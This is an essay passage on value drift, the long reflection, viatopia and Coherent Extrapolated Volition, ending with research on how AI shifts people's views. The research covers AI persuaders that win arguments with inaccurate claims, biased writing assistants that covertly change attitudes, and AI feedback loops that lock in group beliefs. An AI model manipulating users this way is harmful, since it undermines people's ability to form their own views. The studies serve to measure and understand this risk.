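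The scenario may also never happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, don't share many of his views about AI. But the model applies to accelerations smaller than tenfold. At twice the historical pace, a 90-year backlog would build up in 90 years.

MacAskill said in the interview that he expects the acceleration to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He thought economic growth of about 10 percent a year, which China reached at its fastest, would be a good pace. On the backlog model, even this may be too fast. The American economy grew by about 3 percent a year between 1950 and 2020. If technological and social change keep pace with economic output, growth of 10 percent would fit a century of change at that rate into about 31 years and leave a backlog of 69 years.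 China could also adopt many technologies that other countries had already tried, an advantage the world would lack if it grew at 10 percent through new inventions.

### Can people absorb change faster?

The model is useful only if c means something people can measure. The writer Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that people can adapt to only so much change in a short time before they become stressed and disoriented. He drew on work by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to life events. The death of a spouse scored 100, and marriage scored 50 because even welcome changes require people to adjust. People with more points tended to have more illness afterwards, although the link was modest. In principle, c could be the number of points someone can take in a year without becoming ill.

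The grief drug shows that this stress-based measure can't distinguish absorbing a loss from no longer minding it. A widower who took the drug would score 100 points for his wife's death but feel no stress, so by this measure he would have absorbed the loss overnight. A measure based on how quickly people return to work has the same flaw.

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa compared the pace of social change with the length of a generation. In *Social Acceleration* (2013), he described how sons once often took up their fathers' occupations, then people came to choose an occupation for life, and later they might change it several times. He also described a shrinking "present", the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to what to expect. We could estimate the length of that period by asking how long people's knowledge of work or courtship stays useful. That would measure how fast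 the world is changing, but not whether people have come to terms with the change.

Rosa also gave a reason to doubt that better tools will let people catch up. People often use faster technology to do more things rather than to gain free time. If email halves the time it takes to write a message but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on their correspondence. Tools that increase c may increase r in the same way. If AI advisers doubled c in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario but also helped raise r from 10 to 12, the backlog would grow from 90 years to 100.

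MacAskill thinks AI advice could help, and one of his priorities is making it easier to rely on. He expects private companies to adopt it quickly but governments to be slower, because of procurement and data privacy rules and doubts about whether handing power to machines is legitimate. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether the US Congress could sit 24 hours a day. MacAskill thought this probably wouldn't come close to being enough. Three eight-hour shifts would at best triple the time available for decisions, and if that tripled c, the backlog would still be 70 years.

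Some effects also take a lifetime to observe. MacAskill gives the example of an ideal trial of how early eating habits affect life expectancy, which would take about 70 years. Similarly, if a drug changed how teenagers formed attachments, nobody could observe its effect on fifty-year marriages for at least fifty years. AI might predict the effect much sooner, but people would have to decide whether to trust the prediction, and even if they did, they would not have lived with the result. One of Yudkowsky's laws is that telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them.

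c probably isn't a single number. People can learn to use a new phone in days, but a society may need a generation to learn how phones affect friendship. A tenfold acceleration might cause few problems for the first kind of learning but overwhelm the second.

### Why slowness is not enough

Even if people absorbed every change as it arrived, they could still lose most of what they cared about. Suppose each change preserves 98 percent of what mattered to them just before it. After 35 changes, about 49 percent of the original is left (0.98³⁵). As with the woman who replaced ten features a year, a slower pace would only delay the loss, though it would give people more time to notice it.

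Small steps aren't necessarily better than a big one either. A single change that kept 70 percent of what mattered would look far more alarming than any of the 35 steps, yet it would preserve more than would remain after all 35. Yudkowsky's preference for small changes makes sense only if people use the chance to stop or change direction between them.

The 2 percent is a net figure, and it leaves out anything new that people come to care about. Someone who lost half of her old attachments might have new ones that she valued just as much. Yudkowsky would welcome some of this. He thought Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by parts of the modern world, partly because it has improved since Franklin's time. The calculation shows only that a slow pace doesn't preserve the attachments people started with. A value conservative wants to preserve them, and many people assume that going slowly will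 do so.

### Looking back and stepping back

One remedy is to compare each stage with the starting point as well as with the stage before. If people agreed to keep at least 80 percent of what originally mattered, they could take eleven steps that each kept 98 percent, but not a twelfth. To take all 35 steps and stay above 80 percent, they could lose no more than about 0.6 percent at each step. People who saw these figures at the start might decide to take fewer steps, or to accept larger losses only for the changes they wanted most.

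But a fixed minimum would eventually stop people from making changes they had good reason to want. Franklin would probably have set it too high, just as approval across a chain of selves can give the first self a permanent veto. Losing a fifth of what originally mattered could instead trigger a review, in which people would have to find out what had gone and why before deciding whether to continue. They would need a good record of the starting point, including what people loved and their reasons, since a list of the rules they lived by would leave out most of what had changed.

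Making steps reversible could reduce the losses as well as preserve option value. If people restored half of what they lost at each step, 35 steps would leave about 70 percent instead of 49. But an early step may be hard to undo once later ones depend on it. If Yudkowsky is right about how closely the parts of the brain fit together, undoing the third change after the twentieth might mean undoing most of the changes in between.

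People would also have to want to go back. *Changing Emotions* warns that after the wrong shift in emotions "you won't want to change back", and Yudkowsky asked why a past self's wish to return should bind the present self. A change that wears off would partly avoid this problem. If the grief drug wore off after three months, a widower could agree to spend a month without it before deciding whether to take it again. He would then decide while he could feel what he had lost, so the arrangement wouldn't depend on a contented user asking for his grief back. But it would be cruel if his grief was unbearable, and it wouldn't work if the drug had lasting effects.

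Communities could also change at different speeds. Toffler proposed "enclaves of the past", places that deliberately limited novelty so that people could go there to escape the pace of change. He thought the wider society should subsidise them as insurance, so that if a new technology did terrible harm, some people would have avoided it. Such communities could also help others notice gradual losses. For example, a widower whose neighbours had all taken a drug to stop grief could visit a town where people still mourned, and might realise that he missed mourning.

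The comparison would become less useful as the communities grew apart. If one changed at the historical rate and the other ten times as fast, after a decade they would be 90 years of change apart. The slower community might find the faster one's values as shocking as Franklin would find ours, and the faster one might treat the slower one as a historical curiosity. Children in both would grow up with a pace of change that others had chosen, although a right to leave would help once they were old enough to use it.

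The slower community would also need protection from the faster one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that under very rapid growth, whoever gets ahead might seize resources and shape regulations before anyone else could respond. The others might then be unable to catch up. Letting communities change at different speeds would therefore require enforceable limits on what the fastest could take. Even with those limits, a slower community could not escape a global disaster.

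### Protective technologies first

Even if people can't slow technology down overall, they may be able to change the order in which it arrives. In 2002, Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development. The philosopher Toby Ord later supported the strategy because stopping a risky technology may be too hard, while speeding up protection against it may still be possible.

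Suppose a technology for making dangerous viruses will arrive in 2035 and an effective defence in 2040, and that each year without the defence carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance over those five years is about 18 percent. If researchers bring the defence forward to 2037, it falls to about 8 percent, even though the dangerous technology still arrives in 2035. If they bring it forward to 2035, the period without a defence disappears.

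The example also gives a reason to go faster. If everything sped up tenfold, the gap would last six months instead of five years, and the total danger would be smaller if the chance of catastrophe per year stayed the same. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that chance to rise considerably during a technology explosion. If it also rose tenfold, shortening the gap would not reduce the total danger. Changing the order reduces the danger in either case.

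The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that, for the far future, the order of changes matters more than their speed. Physical limits mean that growth must eventually level off, so reaching those limits a little sooner makes little difference in the long run, but a catastrophe on the way could do permanent damage. Speed matters more to people who are ill now, because faster progress might bring a cure in time.

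MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protecting against engineered diseases by fitting indoor spaces with far-ultraviolet lights, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens. These measures are fairly uncontroversial, but other technologies are harder to classify. A truly effective missile shield could protect a country, but it could also let that country launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival who expected this might attack first. Surveillance could help the police find someone planning to release a virus, but it could also help a dictator find dissenters. To put technologies in the right order, people would have to predict how others will use them, a kind of prediction that Collingridge and von Neumann distrusted.

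AI could also alter the order in which changes come without anyone intending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments take a long time. Researchers might therefore design many drugs that alter people's attachments before anyone could finish trials of their lifelong effects.

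For changes to values, the protective technology might be an antidote, or a test of whether a treatment has weakened someone's ability to judge it. Researchers could develop both before making a stronger grief drug. But an antidote would help someone with the self-protecting preferences that MacAskill described only if another person had the right to give it. In such cases, delaying the dangerous technology may be safer than relying on the protective one.

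Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea to what they called differential intellectual progress. They wanted society's wisdom, philosophical understanding and grasp of risks to advance faster than its technological power. In the backlog model, this means raising c before r. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend building AI tools for collective decisions now, so that people are already using them when change speeds up. But the same tools may also speed up technology, since an AI that could help a parliament understand a thousand new drugs might also be able to design more of them.

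## Could humanity stop to reflect before it settles its future?

If wisdom can't easily grow faster than technology, people could hold back the most dangerous technologies until they are wise enough to manage them. Ord and MacAskill proposed that humanity as a whole do this through a "long reflection", an extended, safe period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity go through three stages. It would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent loss of its potential, is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and only afterwards take on projects such as settling other star systems.

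MacAskill's main reason for a long reflection is that people have often been confident and badly wrong about morality. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and committed to ethics but defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't live well without it. MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes just as deep. If they spread across the galaxy now, they could take those mistakes with them.

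### How long, and what would have to wait

Proposed lengths for the reflection differ by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. MacAskill compares the delay to the time someone spends thinking before choosing a career. He estimates that the Earth has up to a billion habitable years left and that the stars will burn for a hundred trillion. The table converts each delay into the equivalent share of an 80-year life.

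| Length of reflection | If humanity has a billion years | If it has a hundred trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 42 minutes | 0.025 seconds |
| 10,000 years | 7 hours | 0.25 seconds |
| 1,000,000 years | 29 days | 25 seconds |

These delays look trivial for humanity as a whole, but ten thousand years is about 400 generations. Unless people lived much longer, nearly all of them would die before the reflection ended, whereas a person who thinks before choosing a career usually lives to enjoy it.

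MacAskill once described ten billion people debating for 10,000 years without moving to the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. Ord's examples of steps that should wait include genetically improving human biology. In comments on Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that he would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or a spread through the galaxy. Other science and technology could continue. People could adopt one of the radical steps before the whole reflection ended, once they had found it worthwhile and either made its risk low or established that the risk was unavoidable. He also wants the reflection to have no formal structure, with philosophy, politics and religion carrying on in their usual messy way, as they have for three thousand years.

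Ord says he always pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. MacAskill's interviews are less clear. In one, he describes obedient AI systems already running the economy while people reflect. He would let these systems offer moral arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, but leave the judgments to people, at least at first.

### Would it need a world government?

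Hanson argued in 2021 that the plan would require a dangerous amount of central control. Many small choices influence one another, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. An authority could guard against nuclear war by watching a limited number of weapons and factories, but to prevent every such change for centuries, it would have to watch nearly everything. Hanson would call this a "world government". The authority might also outlast its purpose, because people who grew up in a static world could come to think that world ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

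Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill proposed to ban all change. Without such a ban, most of the surveillance would be unnecessary. But some authority would still have to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, and if computers kept getting cheaper, that could eventually require intrusive inspections.

Someone would also have to decide which changes count as radical. In an online exchange, a defender of the idea suggested allowing any change that people could reverse in principle. Hanson answered that if cost is no object, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. So the restrictions need a limit on how much it would cost to reverse a change. A drug that removed grief might be allowed under any plausible limit because chemists could make an antidote cheaply, even if none of the drug's users ever asked for it.

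Ord's version leaves smaller changes alone, so it also allows values to drift. If each of 400 generations kept 98 percent of what the previous one cared about, only about 0.03 percent of the original would remain. Ord needn't object, since he wants values to improve, which requires them to change. But he does need a reason to expect that good arguments, rather than fashion or convenience, would change people's values. He relies mainly on the moral progress of the past three thousand years.

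Part of the disagreement with Hanson is about values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work and compete fiercely for it. Many supporters of the long reflection think it should prevent exactly this kind of future. Hanson wrote in the online exchange that this future contains much that he values, probably more than today's world does. He would prefer it, even without any restraints, to a reflection that never ended. Alexander, writing about the book, granted that our ancestors would be just as horrified by us, but he still wanted to defend his own values, however provincial.

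Better evidence about surveillance or treaties wouldn't settle that disagreement. It could help with Hanson's other doubt, about whether the restraints people chose after a long reflection would improve such a world, but only if both sides first agreed on what would count as an improvement.

### Deciding before the deliberation starts

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that humanity couldn't begin the long reflection without first making many of the choices it was meant to postpone. Eliminating the danger of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and either would be hard to undo. MacAskill suggests that people might have enhanced their intelligence by then, but whether to enhance it is one of the main questions the reflection should consider.

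Ord concedes that dividing the process into two stages simplifies it, though he still thinks people should deal with the current dangers before they stop to reflect. In *The Precipice*, he guessed that security would need only a bare minimum of binding international rules. Some of those rules could be temporary. For example, a treaty might lapse every thirty years unless governments renewed it, although countries that expected it to lapse might secretly prepare for a race. So the argument on the EA Forum may be right that people can't finish securing their safety before they start thinking about which options to keep open.

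Dai objects to the order for a different reason. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. They might therefore end the reflection too early or go permanently wrong during it. In his view, humanity can be secure only once it has largely corrected these flaws. Ord replies that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That hope is reasonable if a bad ideology takes centuries to spread, but less so if a new technology spreads it in a year.

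Stocker also expects people to break the agreement. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that waiting would be irrational, and if everyone knew this, nobody would trust the others to wait. But a group that expected to be stopped would have nothing to gain by trying, so an agreement need not fail. Still, even rare breaches matter over such long periods. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each year, the agreement has a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000, and almost no chance of lasting a million. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent breaches for so long.

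He also asks who would do the reflecting and who would make the sacrifices. Philosophers with time to read might enjoy it, while others gave up new technologies for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Ord's narrower restrictions make this less unfair, since most people could still benefit from better medicine and rising living standards. But anyone who died of a disease that superintelligence would have cured would still lose a great deal.

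The people reflecting might also be biased. Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it, and Stocker suspects that later philosophers would similarly excuse whatever had made their own society possible. If reaching safety had involved creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, they would have a strong motive to decide that those AIs didn't matter.

Stocker doubts that there is a single best society to discover. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks that good ways of life can be incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were. MacAskill allows for this, suggesting that one part of civilisation might pursue art and flourishing while others pursued pure bliss. He also considers dividing the universe equally, which would give each of ten billion people about a thousand galaxies to keep or trade. Reflection could therefore be useful even if it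 only showed which disagreements would never go away.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people exaggerate the value of leaving moral questions to wiser descendants. If careful, modest people end up in control of the future, they have already avoided most of the bad outcomes. The worst futures are more likely to come from accidents that keep such people from ever getting control. A plan for reflection does little to prevent those accidents unless the work of reaching security prevents them first.

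### Would people think worse if progress stopped?

Another objection is that stopping material progress would make people worse at reasoning. Tribes that badly misunderstood their surroundings went hungry, and firms that misunderstood their customers went bankrupt. Engineering also taught habits of careful thought that people could use elsewhere. Without growth, war or new frontiers, ideas might spread mainly because they were fun to believe or helped people look virtuous. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

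One of Dai's readers raises a related concern in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. The reader thinks morality improved largely because technology made good behaviour easier. Rich people once relied on slaves for work that machines and paid staff do now. If that is the main explanation, restricting technology could also slow the moral progress that the reflection is supposed to continue.

Ord's version largely avoids this objection in the short run, because it permits most science and industry. In the long run, growth has to end whether or not anyone reflects. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year would be about 380 times as large after 300 years and about 10⁸⁶ times as large after 10,000 years. That second figure exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and settling the galaxy wouldn't make such growth possible. Any civilisation that lasts long enough will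 have to learn to think well without growth, so the objection is more about when this should happen than whether it should.

Competition is also poor at correcting some moral errors. Builders who misjudge the strength of a bridge lose out to competitors, but slave owners often prospered for generations. Migration could provide a different test. MacAskill suggests that people's willingness to move to a society is some evidence that life there is better. This evidence would be unreliable if the society benefited at the expense of others, for instance by having few children and recruiting adults raised elsewhere.

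A critic could accept all this and still worry that comfort might change what people care about. People often come to care deeply about strangers by seeing them suffer. If humanity solved its urgent problems before it reflected, people who had never seen an emergency would decide what mattered.

### Letting a machine do the reflecting

Many of these difficulties arise because the reflection takes so long, so Stocker considers having a computer do it faster. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done a million times every second. If such a machine could finish the reflection in a few days, nobody would have to give up progress for centuries or resist the temptation to leave for the stars.

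The best-known plan of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to give a superintelligence its first task without letting its programmers impose their own morality on everyone else. The machine would predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on whatever people would agree on.

1. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so the machine concludes that he wants box B.
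2. It considers what kind of person each of them would like to be. Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the machine doesn't count it as something he wants.
3. It predicts how people would influence one another as they matured together, because nobody develops values alone in a padded cell.
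4. It checks how far it can trust these predictions. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now.
5. It looks for wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.
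6. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That isn't a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is a good reason to stop people from destroying it.
7. It asks what humanity would want in its place. The answer might be a different machine, a constitution or nothing at all.

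Yudkowsky changed his mind about steps 5 and 6 before he finished the essay. He worried that if replacing the first design required too much agreement, people might not be able to correct its mistakes. He treated these rules as possible features of a later society, and was unsure whether they belonged in the starting design. He also wanted the machine to shut down safely if it couldn't predict people well enough, or if it predicted that people wouldn't want the scheme.

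The grief drug shows how the method might work. A widower asks for it because he can't bear another night of mourning. The machine might predict that he would still want relief if he knew more, but that he would like to be a man who misses his wife. Other people's wishes would differ, and many might be muddled. Under step 6, the machine would probably not give everyone the drug, but it might block a version that made users unable to want their grief back.

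MacAskill thinks it would be "reckless" to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it, because that would leave people with few options. Yudkowsky's plan is less open to this criticism, since it starts from human wishes and lets those wishes replace the machine. But people would still depend on predictions they couldn't check. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend shouldn't guess at the friend's deeper wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He makes an exception for a superintelligence because it could predict people far better and wouldn't share the human urge to meddle.

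The plan would also require people to build a superintelligence first, which is one of the steps Ord most wants to delay. Even if the predictions were right, people would get the answers without having done the thinking themselves.

### Which idealised self?

Step 2 relies on a better version of Fred, but there may be many better versions of Fred who want different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you would value it. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can describe them only as a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.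 Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

Carlsmith thinks human values are too tangled to exist as a goal written somewhere in the brain, so he cannot check whether galaxy Joe still has the same one. On the view he is examining, a person's values just are whatever the idealising process produces, so there is no independent answer to check the process against.

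Suppose a woman is going to read two books, one in favour of selfishness and one in favour of altruism. Whichever she reads first will persuade her and make the other seem naive. She will have the same information either way, but the order will determine whether she becomes an egoist or an altruist.

Carlsmith discusses three ways to choose between such processes, and none of them settles her case. A rule that ignores her attitudes, such as "get full information", fails because the egoist and altruist versions of her are equally well informed. She could go by her present attitudes, but she may have no view about the order, be torn about it, or choose badly. She could instead ask her idealised self, but each version would probably endorse the order that produced it, just as she could be grateful for a process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips.

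Yudkowsky's plan has the same problem. It predicts people's wishes in the way they would want them predicted, which relies on their present attitudes. It then lets the predicted people redesign the plan, which relies on idealised attitudes. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky recognised that different starting designs might lead to different final ones. He has since said that where a person's values could develop in several directions, the machine should keep those options open rather than choose between them. This is sensible, but it means that the people who built the machine to help with the hardest decisions must still make them themselves.

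Carlsmith still thinks some ways of living would be mistakes. It would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks, for example, because hardly any version of himself that he would take seriously wants to. Perhaps people's idealised selves would agree more about what to avoid than about what to pursue, which would support Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes". Beyond that, Carlsmith would treat idealised selves as advisers. At some point a person has to decide which of them to trust, and that decision partly creates their values.

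If a civilisation reflects for ten thousand years, the order in which people hear arguments could also affect what they conclude. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and he would be more doubtful that one exists if they didn't. But people who had all heard the same arguments in the same order might agree for that reason alone. It would be better evidence if several communities reflected separately and reached the same conclusion. They would have to stay fairly isolated, which might be hard to arrange for even a century.

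### Viatopia

MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea, which he presents in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He uses "viatopia" for a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to look around before they know where to go.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society would be and aim for it, but most earlier utopias now look dreadful. The futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", which resembles what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, means dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when superintelligence raises many huge problems at once, since it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases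 sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

To describe a viatopia, MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. Some things likewise help a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to examine their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. He says the list is provisional.

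The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but others could have continual growth, no fixed waiting period, and no moment when everyone starts on the third stage. The idea of viatopia therefore avoids the objection about stagnation. It also avoids Hanson's complaint about freezing society, because a viatopia could change quickly as long as it kept good futures within reach.

MacAskill's viatopia only partly avoids Stocker's objection. People could improve their safety and their judgment at the same time, rather than finishing one first. But keeping the risk of catastrophe very low might still require powerful international institutions. MacAskill also wants a viatopia's structures to be hard to overturn. That would protect public debate from a dictator, but it might also make the debate hard to reform if it were badly designed.

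Carlsmith's problem also remains. To arrange a debate so that better arguments win, people need some idea of which arguments are better, and different standards could lead to different futures. The definition of viatopia doesn't help, because it depends on whether the society succeeds. A society that followed every item on MacAskill's list and still ended badly would never have been a viatopia, but its citizens couldn't have known that at the time. They could use the list, but its items can conflict. For example, more technological capability may mean more ways to cause a catastrophe.

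A value conservative would also notice that the list protects people's ability to choose a future but not the particular things they love now. A society could preserve that ability while its languages, crafts and mourning customs disappeared. MacAskill could add their preservation to the list, since people can't later choose to keep what has already gone. But this would protect them only as options, which is a weaker reason to keep them than the attachment felt by people who still speak those languages and mourn in those ways.

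The two proposals also seem to differ in timing. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord puts the reflection before superintelligence because he thinks humanity doesn't have to take the risk of building it. Forethought presents viatopia as a goal to guide people through a transition that MacAskill thinks has already begun. If companies build superintelligence before anyone can stop them, Ord's version will come too late, and viatopia will be the more useful guide. But people would then have to work out what they value while living with machines that could influence their conclusions.

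## Does AI change people's values while they are still deciding?

The long reflection and viatopia both depend on people making up their own minds, and many people already use AI when they do. They discuss politics with it, write with its help and ask it whether to leave their partners. If it changes what they care about in the process, they could reach conclusions they would never have reached without it. Books and friends also change people's values, so influence isn't bad in itself, but some of AI's influence could amount to value drift.

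Researchers have mostly measured opinions and short-term behaviour, which are not the same as values. Suppose a woman who cares about poor families opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks it destroys jobs. If an AI persuades her that it doesn't, her opinion of the policy changes but she cares about poor families as much as before. She might also give £1 to a charity after a moving conversation and never think about the charity again. To show that her values had changed, researchers would have to find out what moves her, what she thinks she has reason to protect and what she would be upset to lose, and then ask her again much later.

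### Arguing with an AI

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

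The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control conversation, they raised agreement by about 8 points, while AI raised it by about 13. After training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters still trailed it by about 4 points.

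AI seems to have won by making more claims. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI changed people's opinions using factual claims and arguments, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. These results cast doubt on whether people changed their minds for good reasons, which would count in favour of the change. People who can't tell good reasons from bad ones may end up agreeing with whoever gives them the most reasons.

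Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months after the conversations. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from these three experiments rated the same proposals again. Among these participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect either effect.

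The study measured policy opinions and one very small sacrifice, but it did not test whether anyone's values had changed. The follow-up is mildly reassuring about a single conversation but doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to AI every day. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, the total would be 19 points. The effects might also overlap or fade, and the researchers recommend testing repeated conversations.

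If rival campaigns used equally good AI, their persuasion might cancel out. The company that built the AI would still have an advantage, because it could decide which positions the AI would argue for. People could therefore hear plenty of argument on both sides of most questions, but very little on the few that AI companies preferred to avoid.

### Writing with an AI

Writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence may influence people less openly than an AI that argues with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

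Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, and her colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants who wrote with a biased assistant moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale.

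That is roughly an eighth of the scale's full range, which looks similar to the shift of 13 points out of 100 that AI produced when it argued openly. The topics and comparison groups differ too much to say which kind of influence is stronger, but these writers were trying to express their own views and had not asked anyone to change them. Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, so labelling an assistant as biased may not be enough to protect its users.

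*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests an explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant search their own memories less and spend more effort judging and developing the assistant's ideas. A woman writing about the death penalty might have begun with a murder trial that divided her town. If the assistant suggests a sentence about the cost of appeals, she may write about costs instead. Even if she rejects the suggestion, it has changed what she considers first. That could matter a lot if her conclusion depends on the order in which she meets the arguments, as in Carlsmith's example of the two books.

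These experiments surveyed people's opinions after the writing task. Such surveys can't show whether the woman would hold the same opinion a month later, let alone whether she would care more or less about justice. Her opinion might return to what it was before if she stopped using the assistant, but many people will use one every day.

### Everyone learning from the same AI

If millions of people use the same assistant, a small bias in it could move a whole population in one direction. People's opinions might also converge without any initial bias if an AI learned those opinions from them and then taught them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this process.

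In the model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers their own evidence and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The people treat its report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their more confident beliefs back to the AI.

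Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each time old evidence goes from the AI to the people and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, this equals 0.25. The repeated evidence shrinks to a quarter on each round trip, and new observations eventually correct any early mistakes. With weights of 0.2, it equals 4. Old evidence then grows much faster than people can gather new evidence, and they become certain of whatever answer the early observations favoured. Qiu and colleagues prove that above a value of 1, the group has no chance of settling on the truth.

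Real people are better protected than those in the model because they talk to one another, check facts and may trust an AI less if they know where it got its opinions. The model also concerns a question with a right answer, and questions of value may not have one. It shows how a group could become too confident too early, but it would need further assumptions to show that people would come to love the same things.

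Some laboratory evidence supports the model's assumption that people defer to AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer on about a third of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them. But they may have had little reason to care about the faces, and people might defer much less on a subject they care about.

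Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four political and social questions. On each question, the group ended up near one extreme. But a language model played both the people and the authority, so the result may reflect how such models respond to instructions rather than how humans change their minds.

Their evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, which could happen if the new version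 had learned from people influenced by the old one.

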